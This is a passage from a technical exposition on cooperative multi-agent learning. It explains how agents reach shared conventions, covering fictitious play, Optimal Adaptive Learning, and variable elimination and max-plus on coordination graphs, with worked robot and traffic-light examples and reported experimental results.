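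Boutilier's paper on learning conventions studies this rule and a Bayesian version in which agents start with beliefs about one another. With the type of belief Boutilier uses, each count begins at a starting value, such as one imaginary sighting of each action, and agents add one to it whenever they see that action.

At the obstacle, the first few encounters can go like this. Both robots have ruled out going straight on.

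| Encounter | Robot 1's count of partner's left, right | Robot 2's count of partner's left, right | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | robot 1 left, robot 2 right: 0 |
| **2** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | both indifferent; suppose the coins give left, right: 0 |
| **3** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | robot 1 right, robot 2 left: −10 |
| **4** | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | robot 1 left, robot 2 right: 0 |
| **5** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | both indifferent, so they toss coins again |

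The robots keep crossing because each one responds to where its partner used to go. They can stop only when both are exactly indifferent and choose at random, which happens on encounters 2, 5, 8 and so on. Half of those attempts succeed, so the robots first agree on the fifth encounter on average. After that, every encounter strengthens both robots' expectations, so they keep agreeing.

For two agents with two actions, the gap between coin tosses depends on the payoffs. Robot 1 is indifferent when it expects its partner to go right with probability 2/3, and the denominator, 3, is the number of encounters from one toss to the next. Boutilier gives a harder game in which matching is worth 4, one kind of mismatch is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The critical probability there is 4/7, so the agents toss coins on the sixth encounter and on every seventh one after that. If $g$ is this denominator,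 the probability that the agents are still uncoordinated when they reach encounter $k$ is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{\lfloor k/g\rfloor}.$$

When all mismatches are worth the same, $g=2$, and in one run out of 1,024 two agents reach their twentieth encounter without ever having agreed. In Boutilier's harder game, this happens in a quarter of runs. If the critical probability is irrational, the probability estimated from the agents' counts never equals it, and two agents that start out choosing mismatched actions will do so forever.

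Random tie-breaking is essential. If agent 1 always breaks ties by choosing left and agent 2 by choosing right, they will fail to coordinate every time. This may be why Wang and Sandholm, in *Learning Near-Pareto-Optimal Conventions in Polynomial Time*, warn that basic fictitious play need not converge in coordination games, while Boutilier, who requires agents to break ties at random, finds that it converges.

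With two agents, two actions and equal payoffs for all mismatches, counting is slower than guessing. The agents agree on the third encounter on average, compared with the second if they choose at random every time. Counting is faster in larger teams. Boutilier simulated ten agents that each had ten actions and had to choose the same one. Agents guessing at random would need a billion attempts on average, but agents that responded to their counts had almost always coordinated by the fourth attempt. Some action is usually a little more popular than the rest after the first round, and nearly everyone moves to it.

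### When agents see only the outcome

An agent may see where its teammate ended up but not what the teammate tried to do. In an example from Boutilier, two agents each try to go left or right, and each ends up on the opposite side with probability 0.1. They score if they finish on the same side. An agent that sees its partner on the right adds 0.9 to its count for "right" and 0.1 to its count for "left", because the partner probably meant to go right.

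In the Bayesian version, the size of the split also depends on what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose agent 1 first goes left, agent 2 goes right, and both moves succeed. Agent 1's counts for its partner's left and right become 1.1 and 1.9, so it goes right next time, while agent 2 goes left. Agent 1's counts are then about 1.94 and 2.06. Because they are not exactly equal, agent 1 strictly prefers one move and does not choose at random. As long as both moves keep succeeding, the agents will never coordinate.

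A failed move can help the agents coordinate, because it may put both on the same side and lead each to expect the other there. In Boutilier's simulations, the agents therefore took longer to agree when their actions were more reliable. Letting them choose at random among nearly best actions helped slightly. Fictitious play worked better in this setting. It ignores prior beliefs and always adds 0.9 and 0.1 to its counts of the other agent's actions, so two opposite observations cancel exactly and the agents choose at random almost as often as if they could see each other's actions.

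These learners must keep updating their counts and computing best responses indefinitely, and a run of failed moves can still push them out of an agreement. To fix this, Boutilier has agents permanently rule out joint actions, using only evidence they all share. After each encounter, each agent computes how likely the outcome would have been under each optimal joint action and discards any that makes the outcome less likely than another does.

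If both agents end up on the left, the outcome had probability 0.81 under "both left" and 0.01 under "both right". So both agents discard "both right" and go left from then on, even if they had both been trying to go right. If they end up on different sides, the outcome was equally likely under "both left" and "both right", so the agents discard neither.

An agent must leave its own action out of this calculation, even though including it would give a more accurate answer. Its partner doesn't have access to that action, so the two agents could permanently discard different joint actions. An agent can safely use a private estimate only for decisions it can still reverse.

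Adding this rule made agreement faster in both games that Boutilier reports. In the larger game, with three actions per agent, the agents always coordinated after a single encounter, but this was a favourable case because every outcome pointed to just one optimal joint action. The rule cannot distinguish between two optimal joint actions that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The agents must then keep learning, though they may have fewer candidates left. Boutilier describes the experiments as suggestive but not conclusive.

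### Optimal Adaptive Learning

So far the agents have known the rewards, so they could ignore everything except the optimal joint actions. Agents that have to learn the rewards from their own noisy samples may disagree about what is optimal, and they may be drawn to inferior equilibria. In 2002, Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, introduced Optimal Adaptive Learning, the first algorithm proved to reach an optimal joint policy with probability 1 in any task of this kind. The agents see the state and all the actions, and each follows the same procedure:

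1. Record the average reward and the observed next states for each joint action in each state, and use them to estimate the joint Q-values.
2. In each state, build a virtual game. A joint action pays 1 if its estimated value is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the highest, and 0 otherwise.
3. Choose an action for the virtual game by looking at a random sample of recent plays.
4. Now and then, play a random action instead, less often as time goes on but never stopping altogether.
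5. Reduce $\varepsilon$ as the data accumulate, and rebuild the virtual games.

The virtual game removes the attraction of inferior equilibria. Wang and Sandholm illustrate this with three agents that have three actions each. Three joint actions have a reward of 10, six are inferior equilibria with a reward of 5, and the other 18 have a reward of −20. An agent that leaves one of the inferior equilibria on its own loses 25, so ordinary learners can get stuck there. In the virtual game, the three optimal joint actions have a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0, so an agent at an inferior equilibrium loses nothing by trying another action.

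The tolerance $\varepsilon$ for noise in the estimates must shrink more slowly than the estimation errors. A tolerance proportional to $N^{-1/4}$ meets this condition, where $N$ is the smallest number of times the team has tried any joint action in any state.

Agents choose actions by biased adaptive play. Each agent remembers the last $m$ joint actions in the current state and draws $k$ of them at random. Normally it plays a best response to its teammates' actions in that sample, choosing at random if several are equally good. The random sampling stops the endless miscoordination of fictitious play, because two agents with the same memory can draw different samples and react differently. For example, if $k=1$ and the last four plays alternated between "left, right" and "right, left", each robot is equally likely to copy a left or a right from its teammate, so they agree on the next play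 half the time.

The bias applies when an agent's teammates took the same actions in every play it sampled, those actions belong to an optimal joint action, and at least one of the sampled plays was optimal. The agent then repeats its own action from the most recent optimal play in the sample, even if other actions would be just as good.

The cart moves if at least one of the two robots behind it pushes. After a long run in which both pushed, each robot expects its partner to push again, so pushing and coasting look equally good. The bias keeps both robots pushing. Without it, each would choose between the two actions with equal probability, and both would coast a quarter of the time.

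Wang and Sandholm prove that with probability 1 the agents converge to an optimal joint policy if the tolerance shrinks slowly enough and

$$m\ge k(n+2),$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. With samples of five plays, two agents need to remember 20 plays for each state and ten agents need 60. The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded, that states and actions are finite in number, and that exploration never stops but fades in the limit.

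In the first stage of the proof, the estimates become accurate enough that all the agents have the correct virtual game and keep it. In the second, from any starting point, there is some chance that the agents' samples lead them through a short series of switches to an optimal joint action, and that they repeat it until it fills their memories. Because the number of possible memories is finite, this chance stays above some positive minimum, so the agents eventually fill their memories this way. From then on, every sample shows the same joint action and no agent has a reason to change. The memory has to be longer than the sample so that older plays are still available while the agents make their switches.

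The guarantee does not bound how long this takes, and the agents never know when they have finished. They must also keep trying every joint action in every state, however bad it is. Suppose the second-best joint action at the obstacle were worth 9 instead of 0, and the tolerance were $10N^{-1/4}$. The tolerance would fall below the gap of 1 only after the robots had played each of the nine joint actions more than 10,000 times, including the one in which both drive straight on and lose 10. Ten agents with three actions each would have to keep trying 59,049 joint actions in every state.

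Later algorithms kept this idea but changed some of the components. *Rational and Convergent Model-Free Adaptive Learning for Team Markov Games* (Melo and Ribeiro, 2007) combines biased adaptive play with Q-learning, so agents do not need a model of the task.

Wang and Sandholm's second paper, from 2003, speeds up play for two agents. Each agent consults its memory only once every $k$ plays and repeats its chosen action $k$ times. If the last $k$ plays were all the same equilibrium, the agents keep playing it from then on. They will probably reach a near-optimal equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in the number of actions and the accuracy required. The theorem covers repeated games with as many strict equilibria as each agent has actions, where an equilibrium is strict if any agent would lose by being the only one to leave it. The penalty game with a negative penalty qualifies, but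 the obstacle game does not, because it has three actions per agent and only two strict equilibria.

### When the optimum is not worth the search

A team that discounts future rewards may lose more reward while learning an optimal joint action than it gains from playing that action afterwards. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier raise this objection to methods designed to guarantee or encourage the optimum, and propose agents that take into account the reward lost by exploring. Each agent keeps probabilities over the possible rewards, the effects of actions and its partner's behaviour. It values an action for the reward it expects, what it might learn, and how the action may change what its partner does next.

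They tested two versions of this agent on the penalty game with random rewards, over 30 runs per setting. With an average penalty of −20, FMQ and two optimistic versions of joint-action learning reached an optimum in nearly every run. The Bayesian agents earned more total discounted reward, but one version ended at the inferior equilibrium in 16 of its 30 runs when the discount factor was 0.95. With a penalty of −100, Bayesian agents that started with rough estimates of the rewards ended at the inferior equilibrium in 22 and 23 of 30 runs, but still earned much more than the methods that pursued the optimum.

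With a penalty of −20 and a discount factor of 0.75, one of the two versions of the Bayesian agents earned less than WoLF-PHC, a general-purpose method that changes its policy faster when it is doing badly.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also used the game that agents can enter or avoid, with each agent's action having the opposite effect 5% of the time. The best plan was to enter and then match. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayesian agents found this plan in 18 of 30 runs and WoLF-PHC found it in one. With a discount factor of 0.75, which gives future rewards less weight, the Bayesian agents found it in 15 runs and WoLF-PHC in 17.

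### Finding a shared order by trial

Agents without a shared order of joint actions can also set one up during play, then learn as if a designer had provided it. Brafman and Tennenholtz build on R-MAX, a single-agent algorithm that assumes anything it has not tried often enough gives the highest possible reward, and always takes the action that looks best. Because R-MAX makes no random choices, agents with a common reward and a common order of joint actions can each run a copy for the whole team and play their own part, much as in mQ-learning.

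Agents do not need common names for their actions. They can write each joint action as a list of numbers, so that (3, 4) means the first agent plays its third action and the second agent plays its fourth. Agent 1 does not have to know what agent 2's fourth action is, because agent 2 always uses that number for the same action and both agents learn the pair's value from the reward. The agents only need to know how many actions each of them has and which agent comes first.

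If the agents can see one another's actions, they can work out by playing how many actions each has and who goes first. Each agent first runs through its own actions in order until it gets back to the start, which reveals how many it has. Then each picks an action at random, and the agent that picked the lower-numbered action goes first. If the numbers are equal, the agents can try again. Two agents with three actions each need 1.5 tries on average.

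Agents that cannot see one another's actions can use trial runs:

1. Each agent privately picks an order of the agents at random.
2. It runs R-MAX under that order for a fixed number of steps and records the average reward.
3. The agents repeat these two steps for an agreed number of trials, then return to the orders they used in the trial with the best average.
4. If the average later falls short of what that trial produced, they all move to the next best trial.

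If robots 1 and 2 each list themselves first in a joint action, then when R-MAX selects (3, 4), both play their third action and record the reward under (3, 4), although they played (3, 3). Neither can see the mistake, but such a trial will usually have a low average reward. Because the agents receive the same rewards, they rank the trials identically and return to the same one without communicating.

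Two agents pick the same order half the time. If the designer accepts a 1% chance of overall failure, Brafman and Tennenholtz's condition requires eight trials, each long enough for R-MAX to learn a good policy. The team then reaches a nearly optimal average reward in a polynomial number of steps, even if the agents know only an upper limit on the number of actions. Because reward is averaged over a long run, losses during the trials matter less as the run gets longer. They would matter more if rewards were heavily discounted.

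Larger teams seem to be in trouble because $n$ agents have $n!$ possible orders. Five agents would all pick the same one of 120 orders only once in about 207 million trials. But identical orders are more than the method needs if every agent has the same number of actions. It is enough that each agent puts itself in a different place, since every number in the list then belongs to exactly one agent. That happens with probability

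$$\frac{n!}{n^n},$$

or once in 26 trials for five agents and once in about 2,760 for ten.

More recent algorithms need even less information about other agents. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) gives an algorithm that converges to optimal joint policies without agents seeing one another's actions or using an explicit coordination mechanism. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), each agent sends one random bit per round that indicates whether it is content or discontent with its current value. The agents use these bits to search for the equilibrium that scores highest on the designer's chosen measure of social welfare.

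### Conventions in large populations

In a large population, most agents never meet, so a convention has to spread through pairs and small groups. Vouros (2017), in *Learning Conventions via Social Reinforcement Learning in Complex and Open Settings*, cites several earlier studies in which Q-learners reached conventions well compared with agents using other methods, including fictitious play and WoLF. An agent that learns only from its own rewards does not need a separate model of each agent it meets.

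Vouros also distinguishes agreement among neighbours from a convention that covers the whole society. In a ring of 100 agents that each deal only with their two neighbours, fifty in a row could settle on left and the other fifty on right. Then 98 of the 100 neighbouring pairs agree. An agent at the border matches exactly one neighbour whichever convention it follows, so it has no reason to switch, and both conventions can persist.

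## Choosing a joint action on a coordination graph

To use the lexicographic convention, agents must first find the optimal joint actions, and a large team has too many joint actions to check every one. Fifteen agents with five actions each have about 30 billion. A table of their values would be mostly redundant, though, because an agent's action usually affects only a few others. For example, a traffic light affects the next junction but hardly affects one across town.

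Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, therefore write the joint Q-function as a sum of smaller functions that each depend on a few agents' actions. If every part involves at most two agents, the value of a joint action in the current state is

$$u(\mathbf a)=\sum_i f_i(a_i)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(a_i,a_j),$$

where the last sum runs over the pairs of agents that affect each other directly. A coordination graph has a node for each agent and an edge for each such pair. Fifteen agents joined by 37 edges need 37 tables of 25 payoffs, or 925 numbers in all.

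Each agent also needs to observe only the part of the state that its own payoffs depend on. *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr) gives the example of a manager who runs one section of a warehouse. Her payoff depends directly on her stock and on the sales manager's prices. The customer support team matters to her only because it may affect what the sales manager does.

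Kok and Vlassis (2006) point out in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* that a designer can replace a payoff that depends on more than two agents with pairwise payoffs by adding an artificial agent. For three agents with two actions each, the artificial agent has eight actions, one for each combination, and extra pairwise payoffs force its action to match what the three agents do. The number of actions grows exponentially with the size of the group, so this is practical only for small groups.

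The term "coordination problem" keeps its earlier meaning here, but papers on coordination graphs often use it differently. Kok and Vlassis use it to mean the task of finding a joint action that maximises $u$. A team can complete this search and still miscoordinate, as the two robots at the obstacle do.

### Variable elimination with four traffic lights

Suppose four traffic lights stand at the corners of a city block. Each can be green for north–south traffic (N) or east–west traffic (E). The team earns a payoff for each road whose two lights are both green for traffic along it, and nothing for the other roads.

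| Road | Lights | Both must choose | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Northern street** | 1 and 2 | E | 4 |
| **Southern street** | 3 and 4 | E | 3 |
| **Western avenue** | 1 and 3 | N | 3 |
| **Eastern avenue** | 2 and 4 | N | 4 |

The coordination graph is a ring of four agents, the same one that Guestrin and colleagues use to explain variable elimination. This method removes the agents one at a time. Before an agent is removed, it computes its best response to every combination of its neighbours' actions, and the resulting payoff. Light 4 is removed first. Its neighbours are lights 2 and 3, and its action affects only the eastern avenue and the southern street.

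| Light 2 | Light 3 | Light 4 chooses N | Light 4 chooses E | Best response | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | N | 4 | 0 | N | 4 |
| N | E | 4 | 3 | N | 4 |
| E | N | 0 | 0 | either | 0 |
| E | E | 0 | 3 | E | 3 |

The last column becomes a new payoff table for lights 2 and 3. They share no road, but they now have an edge between them, because light 4's best response depends on both.

Light 3 goes next. It adds the payoff from the western avenue to the new table and finds its best response to lights 1 and 2.

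| Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3 chooses N | Light 3 chooses E | Best response | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | N | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 4 = 4 | N | 7 |
| N | E | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | either | 3 |
| E | N | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | either | 4 |
| E | E | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 | E | 3 |

Light 2 adds the northern street's values to this last column. If light 1 chooses N, the total is 7 with N and 3 with E, so light 2's best response is N. If light 1 chooses E, the total is 4 with N and $4+3=7$ with E, so light 2's best response is E. Only light 1 remains, and both of its actions lead to a total of 7.

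The agents then go through the graph in reverse. Suppose light 1 chooses N. Light 2's best response is N, and lights 3 and 4 in turn each look up their response to N and N, which is also N. All four lights favour north–south traffic, and the two avenues yield $3+4=7$. If light 1 had chosen E, the same steps would have led all four to E, and the two streets would have yielded $4+3=7$.

### Settling the tie

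Variable elimination never lists the optimal joint actions, so a tie between them shows up in the backward pass as an agent with more than one best response. Here that agent is light 1, but it would have been another light if that light had been eliminated last. If all the optimal joint actions give light 1 the same action, the tie appears at the first later agent whose action differs between them. The tied rows in the tables for lights 3 and 4 are harmless, because those combinations of their neighbours' actions don't come up when everyone plays a best response.

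How light 1 should choose between tied actions depends on whether the other lights will learn its choice. In Kok and Vlassis's method, an agent with several best responses picks one at random, since it always tells its neighbours what it has chosen. Any of the tied actions works because the remaining agents have best responses ready for each. This is the same procedure as announcing choices in turn, except that each agent has less to look up and fewer agents to tell. Light 4, for instance, needs to hear from lights 2 and 3 but not from light 1.

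Without messages, each light can run the whole calculation itself and play its own part of the result. But if each light tosses its own coin to break light 1's tie, some may get "all N" and others "all E". All four lights agree one time in eight, and the average payoff is 3.5, half the best possible.

Vlassis prevents this by requiring all payoffs and an ordering of each agent's actions to be common knowledge. Each copy breaks a tie by taking the tied action that comes first in that ordering. If N comes before E, all four copies choose N for light 1 and then agree on the actions of the other lights.

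In the backward pass, each agent takes its first action that fits the choices already made and still leads to an optimal joint action. This again follows the lexicographic convention, with agents ranked in the reverse of the order in which they left the graph. The agents find the first optimal joint action in this ordering without comparing complete joint actions.

The elimination order therefore serves as the ranking of the agents, so they have to share it too. Vlassis writes that each agent may eliminate the others in its own order and still find the same joint action, which is true when the optimum is unique but not when there is a tie. At the crossroads, where exactly one of two cars should go, suppose both cars rank "cross" above "stop" and each eliminates itself first. In car 1's calculation, car 2 is eliminated last, finds its two actions equally good and crosses, so car 1 stops. Car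 2 likewise calculates that car 1 will cross, so it stops too. If each car eliminates the other first, both cross and they crash. *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by assuming that the order is fixed in advance and known to all agents.

Without messages, the agents lose much of what they gained by splitting up the payoffs. A light that exchanges messages with its neighbours needs only the payoffs and traffic counts for its own roads, but one that runs the whole calculation alone needs them for every road. Its numbers must also be identical to every other light's, as with a full joint table.

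### How the cost grows

For four lights with two actions each, variable elimination takes more work than checking all 16 joint actions. It checks eight combinations each for lights 4 and 3, four for light 2 and two for light 1, for a total of 22. It saves work when there are more lights. For a ring of 20 lights, it checks 150 combinations instead of 1,048,576 joint actions.

The cost depends on the induced width, which is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has at the moment it leaves the graph. That count includes the edges added along the way. An agent with $w$ neighbours must examine $|A|^{w+1}$ combinations if everyone has $|A|$ actions, so $n$ agents need at most about

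$$n\,|A|^{w+1}$$

steps. (*Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) has $w$ as the exponent, because it includes the departing agent in the count.) A chain has width 1 and a ring has width 2, however long they are. If every agent is linked to every other, the width is $n-1$ and the method saves nothing.

The order of elimination can greatly affect the size of the tables. Suppose one agent is linked to nine others that are not linked to each other, and each agent has five actions. If the central agent leaves first, its table must list a best response to every combination of the other nine agents' actions, which takes nearly two million rows. If the nine leave first, each needs a table of only five rows. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known fast method always works, but Kok and Vlassis mention a good rule of thumb, which is to start with the agent that has the fewest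 neighbours.

### Max-plus on a chain of three agents

Max-plus avoids these large tables by having neighbouring agents exchange messages about the payoffs they can achieve. Agent $i$ sends agent $j$ one number for each of $j$'s actions:

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j)=\max_{a_i}\Big\{f_i(a_i)+f_{ij}(a_i,a_j)+\sum_{k\ne j}\mu_{ki}(a_i)\Big\},$$

where the sum runs over $i$'s other neighbours. The message estimates the most that agent $i$, and the part of the graph behind it, can earn for each action of agent $j$. Agent $i$ leaves out what it heard from $j$, so that $j$'s own information doesn't come back to it as if it were new. The agents update their messages until these stop changing. Each then adds up what it has received,

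$$g_i(a_i)=f_i(a_i)+\sum_j\mu_{ji}(a_i),$$

and chooses the action with the highest total. The messages never add edges to the graph, and an agent with ten neighbours adds up ten short lists instead of examining every combination of their actions.

On a graph without cycles, the messages stop changing after finitely many steps, and $g_i(a_i)$ is then the highest total the team can earn if agent $i$ plays $a_i$. If every agent has a single best action, those actions together are the optimal joint action. The robots at the obstacle, however, could not choose between their actions using this quantity.

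Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 stand in a chain, each has actions 0 and 1, and each neighbouring pair earns 1 for matching. "All 0" and "all 1" are both worth 2. Agent 1 tells agent 2 that it can bring 1 if agent 2 plays 0 and 1 if agent 2 plays 1. Agent 3 sends the same. Agent 2 tells agent 1 that the rest of the chain can bring 2 either way, because agents 2 and 3 can both match whatever agent 1 does, and it sends agent 3 the same numbers. The messages have settled, and every agent has

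$$g_i(0)=g_i(1)=2.$$

These numbers are correct, but the agents have no reason from them to prefer one action. If each agent chooses by tossing its own fair coin, all three match with probability $2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^3=\tfrac14$, and they earn 1 on average, half the optimum.

Taking the first action in the list would work here, since all three agents would play 0. It would fail if neighbours had to choose different actions, as at the crossroads.

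### Fixing the actions in order

Kok and Vlassis note that when the agents' best actions are not unique, the agents can fix them one after another, with each telling its neighbours what it has chosen. Agent 1 might choose 0 and tell agent 2. Agent 2 now scores its own actions with agent 1's action fixed, adding what it heard from agent 3:

$$a_2=0:\ 1+1=2,\qquad a_2=1:\ 0+1=1.$$

It chooses 0 and tells agent 3, which also chooses 0. If the agents cannot talk at this stage but all know every payoff, each can run the steps for the whole chain and take the first action at every tie, as with variable elimination.

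Kok and Vlassis require the agents to set the order of their choices in advance, but not every order works. If agents 1 and 3 choose before agent 2, neither knows the other's choice, and half the time one plays 0 and the other plays 1. Agent 2 can then match only one of them, and the team earns 1. On a graph without cycles, one agent should choose first and the others should follow outward along the edges, so that each later agent learns exactly one neighbour's choice before making its own.

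### Adding small random payoffs

Instead of settling the tie after the messages, agents can remove it beforehand by adding a tiny random payoff to each of their actions. Cohen, Rachmut and colleagues (2025), in *Separate but equal*, trace this method to earlier work by Farinelli and colleagues. For the chain, the draws might be:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
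| **Action 0** | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2.006 |
| **Action 1** | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 2.011 |

The messages now carry these small amounts along the chain. Agent 1's own draw is larger for action 0, but the message from agent 2 is 2.003 for action 0 and 2.010 for action 1. Adding its own payoffs, agent 1 gets totals of 2.006 and 2.011, so it chooses action 1. Agents 2 and 3 get the same totals and also choose action 1.

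The method works because any two joint actions differ in at least one agent's action, so their random payoffs almost never add up to the same number. The random payoffs must be small enough that a worse joint action doesn't end up with the highest total. If each lies between 0 and $\delta$, the totals of $n$ agents shift by at most $n\delta$, so the team still finds an optimum whenever the next best joint action is worse by more than that. In the chain the next best total is 1, so any $\delta$ below one third is small enough. If the designer doesn't know the gap, the team's choice may fall short of the optimum, but by at most $n\delta$.

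When the agents exchange messages, each can draw its own random numbers, because the messages pass on the effect of those numbers to everyone. When every agent runs its own copy of the whole calculation, all the copies need the same random numbers, for instance from a shared seed. Otherwise, each copy would favour "all 0" or "all 1" by chance, and the team would again fail three times in four.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses shared noise in a similar way for exploration. The system trains teams of up to ten agents to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. It adds random noise to the payoff tables before the agents exchange messages, so that they explore a joint action together instead of each exploring on its own. The noise would also break any exact tie. Without it, each agent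 takes the action with the highest message total, which is the step that fails in the chain.

### Graphs with cycles

In a graph with cycles, an agent's message can travel around a cycle and return to the agent, which treats it as new information. The message values keep growing, and the agents' choices may never settle. Kok and Vlassis subtract the average from each message to keep the values small, but this doesn't guarantee that the messages converge. *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016), a survey of a neighbouring field where the method is called max-sum, describes a variant that removes edges until no cycles are left. This variant solves the simpler problem exactly and can bound how far its solution is from the optimum on the full graph.

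Adding small random payoffs is also a less reliable way to break ties here. Cohen and colleagues study graphs with a single cycle, where max-plus finds the optimum if the messages converge, and prove that the random payoffs need not prevent ties if the messages oscillate. A ring of three agents with two actions each, where each pair earns 1 for choosing different actions, illustrates the problem. At most two of the three pairs can differ, so the best total is 2. The message giving agent 1 the value of action 0 is calculated as if agent 3 plays 1, agent 2 plays 0 to differ from agent 3, and agent 1 plays 1 to differ from agent 2. After one trip round the ring, the calculation therefore has agent 1 playing both actions.

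After six rounds, the messages about action 0 and action 1 have each collected every agent's random payoffs for both actions, so the two messages are exactly equal. Each agent must then choose using only its own random payoffs, which is no better than flipping a private coin, and a quarter of the time all three choose the same action and earn nothing. Cohen and colleagues show that such ties return at regular intervals when the oscillation starts immediately, but depend on what the messages collected beforehand when it starts later. In their experiments, ties between an agent's actions were common in runs that did not converge.

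Variable elimination handles this ring easily because its width is only 2. On graphs too dense for it, Kok and Vlassis use an "anytime" version of max-plus. The agents occasionally compute the total payoff of their current joint action and store that action only if it beats the one already stored. This version can also break ties. If the three agents in the chain toss fresh coins in each of ten rounds and check the total every time, they miss the optimum only about 6% of the time. Their stored actions match because they all come from the same round, much as in Distributed Q-learning. However, checking the total requires extra messages, which the agents pass along a spanning tree of the graph.

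### How the two methods compare

Kok and Vlassis compared the methods on 3,000 randomly generated graphs, each with 15 agents and between 8 and 37 edges. They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution, ran max-plus for 100 rounds, and repeated the test with ten actions per agent instead of five. The induced width rose quickly with the number of edges:

| Average number of neighbours | Average induced width |
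|---|---|
| **1 to 2** | 1.2 |
| **2 to 3** | 3.0 |
| **3 to 4** | 4.9 |
| **4 to 5** | 6.4 |

Variable elimination was faster on graphs with fewer than about 2.5 neighbours per agent. On the densest graphs, it was far slower:

| Graphs with about five neighbours per agent | Variable elimination | Max-plus |
|---|---|---|
| **Five actions** | 23.8 seconds | 10 milliseconds |
| **Ten actions** | 340 seconds | 32 milliseconds |

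The figure of 340 seconds makes variable elimination look better than it is, because it leaves out the graphs on which the method ran out of memory. With ten actions, that happened on 466 of the 700 graphs with more than four neighbours per agent. A modern computer would be faster than the 2006 one used for these timings, but the tables would need just as much memory.

Max-plus was fast, but its joint actions were not always optimal. On graphs with fewer than two neighbours per agent, it came close to the optimal payoff within a few rounds. On denser graphs its average payoff was lower, and a single run typically swung between good and bad joint actions. The anytime version found nearly optimal joint actions on every set of graphs, though it needed more rounds on the denser ones.

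Later work found a similar pattern in planning, where agents simulate many possible futures and pick a joint action at every simulated step. In *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs*, Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues (2021) replaced variable elimination with max-plus in such a planner. On a standard test problem, the max-plus version did as well or better with the same settings and ran much faster. It also handled teams of delivery drones too large for the other planners tested. A planner can stop max-plus after any round and use the current answer, whereas variable elimination has no answer until its backward pass ends.

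The comparison on random graphs tests only how well each method searches for the best joint action. Two joint actions almost never tie when the payoffs come from a normal distribution, so max-plus loses payoff there because of cycles. Hand-written payoffs, such as 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, easily produce ties. Either method then finds the best total with little computation, but the agents still need a message or a convention to choose the same optimal joint action. They also need one when they have to learn the payoffs first, unless noise in their shared estimates happens to break the tie for all of them.

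The graph does show which agents have to agree. A town with ten blocks like the one above, and no roads that link their payoffs, has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ optimal joint actions. The four lights within a block need to share a rule for breaking the tie, but different blocks can use different rules, so the lights in one block may favour the avenues while those in the next favour the streets.

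## Learning a coordination graph and its payoffs

Variable elimination and max-plus require the payoff on every edge of the graph as input. Agents that are still learning must estimate these payoffs from rewards, and they usually cannot tell which pair of agents earned a given reward.

### Dividing the reward among the edges

In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr correct every local payoff by the same error, the gap between the team's estimated total and its target. The combined correction can overshoot so far that the error grows. If twelve agents each hold one local payoff and the learning rate is 0.2, each payoff moves by 20% of the gap, so the total moves by 240% of it and the new error is 1.4 times the old one. When Kok and Vlassis tested this method, the values diverged and the agents ended up choosing at random.

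Their own method, Sparse Cooperative Q-learning, gives each edge only its share of the reward. Every agent $i$ receives an individual reward $R_i$, and the team's reward is the sum. Each edge has its own table $Q_{ij}$, which the agents update after every step:

$$Q_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j)\leftarrow Q_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j)+\alpha\left[\frac{R_i}{|\Gamma(i)|}+\frac{R_j}{|\Gamma(j)|}+\gamma\,Q_{ij}(s',a_i^*,a_j^*)-Q_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j)\right].$$

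Here $|\Gamma(i)|$ is the number of neighbours agent $i$ has, and $\mathbf a^*$ is the joint action with the highest total over all edges in the next state. The agents find $\mathbf a^*$ by variable elimination or max-plus.

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 form a chain and receive rewards of 4, 6 and 2. Agent 2 has two neighbours, so its reward is split equally between its two edges. The edge between agents 1 and 2 gets $4+3=7$ and the edge between agents 2 and 3 gets $3+2=5$, which add up to the team's reward of 12. The next-state terms add up in the same way, so the sum of the tables changes just as a single controller's estimate would.

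The update works only if all the edges use the same $\mathbf a^*$, so breaking a tie inconsistently can cause errors in learning as well as in the choice of action. Suppose two edges share an agent. In the next state, the first edge is worth 10 if both its agents go left, the second is worth 10 if both go right, and all other actions are worth 0. "All left" and "all right" both total 10. If the first edge used "all left" in its update and the second used "all right", their targets would add up to 20, which no joint action can earn.

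In Kok and Vlassis's main experiment, 12 agents repeatedly chose among four actions each, which gives about 17 million joint actions. The experiment covered 480 random graphs. On each edge, one pair of actions gave a reward between 5 and 15, pairs with only one of those two actions gave 0, and every other pair gave between 0 and 10. The table shows the percentage of the best possible reward that the agents earned after 15,000 rounds.

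| | 1 to 2 neighbours per agent | 4 to 5 neighbours per agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Same error for every payoff** | 41.1 | too slow to run |
| **Independent learners** | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| **Random search, keeping the best joint action** | 92.7 | 91.0 |
| **One table per edge, update above** | 98.6 | 92.6 |
| **One table per edge, error computed per agent** | 99.1 | 96.5 |
| **One table per agent and all its neighbours** | 100.0 | too slow to run |

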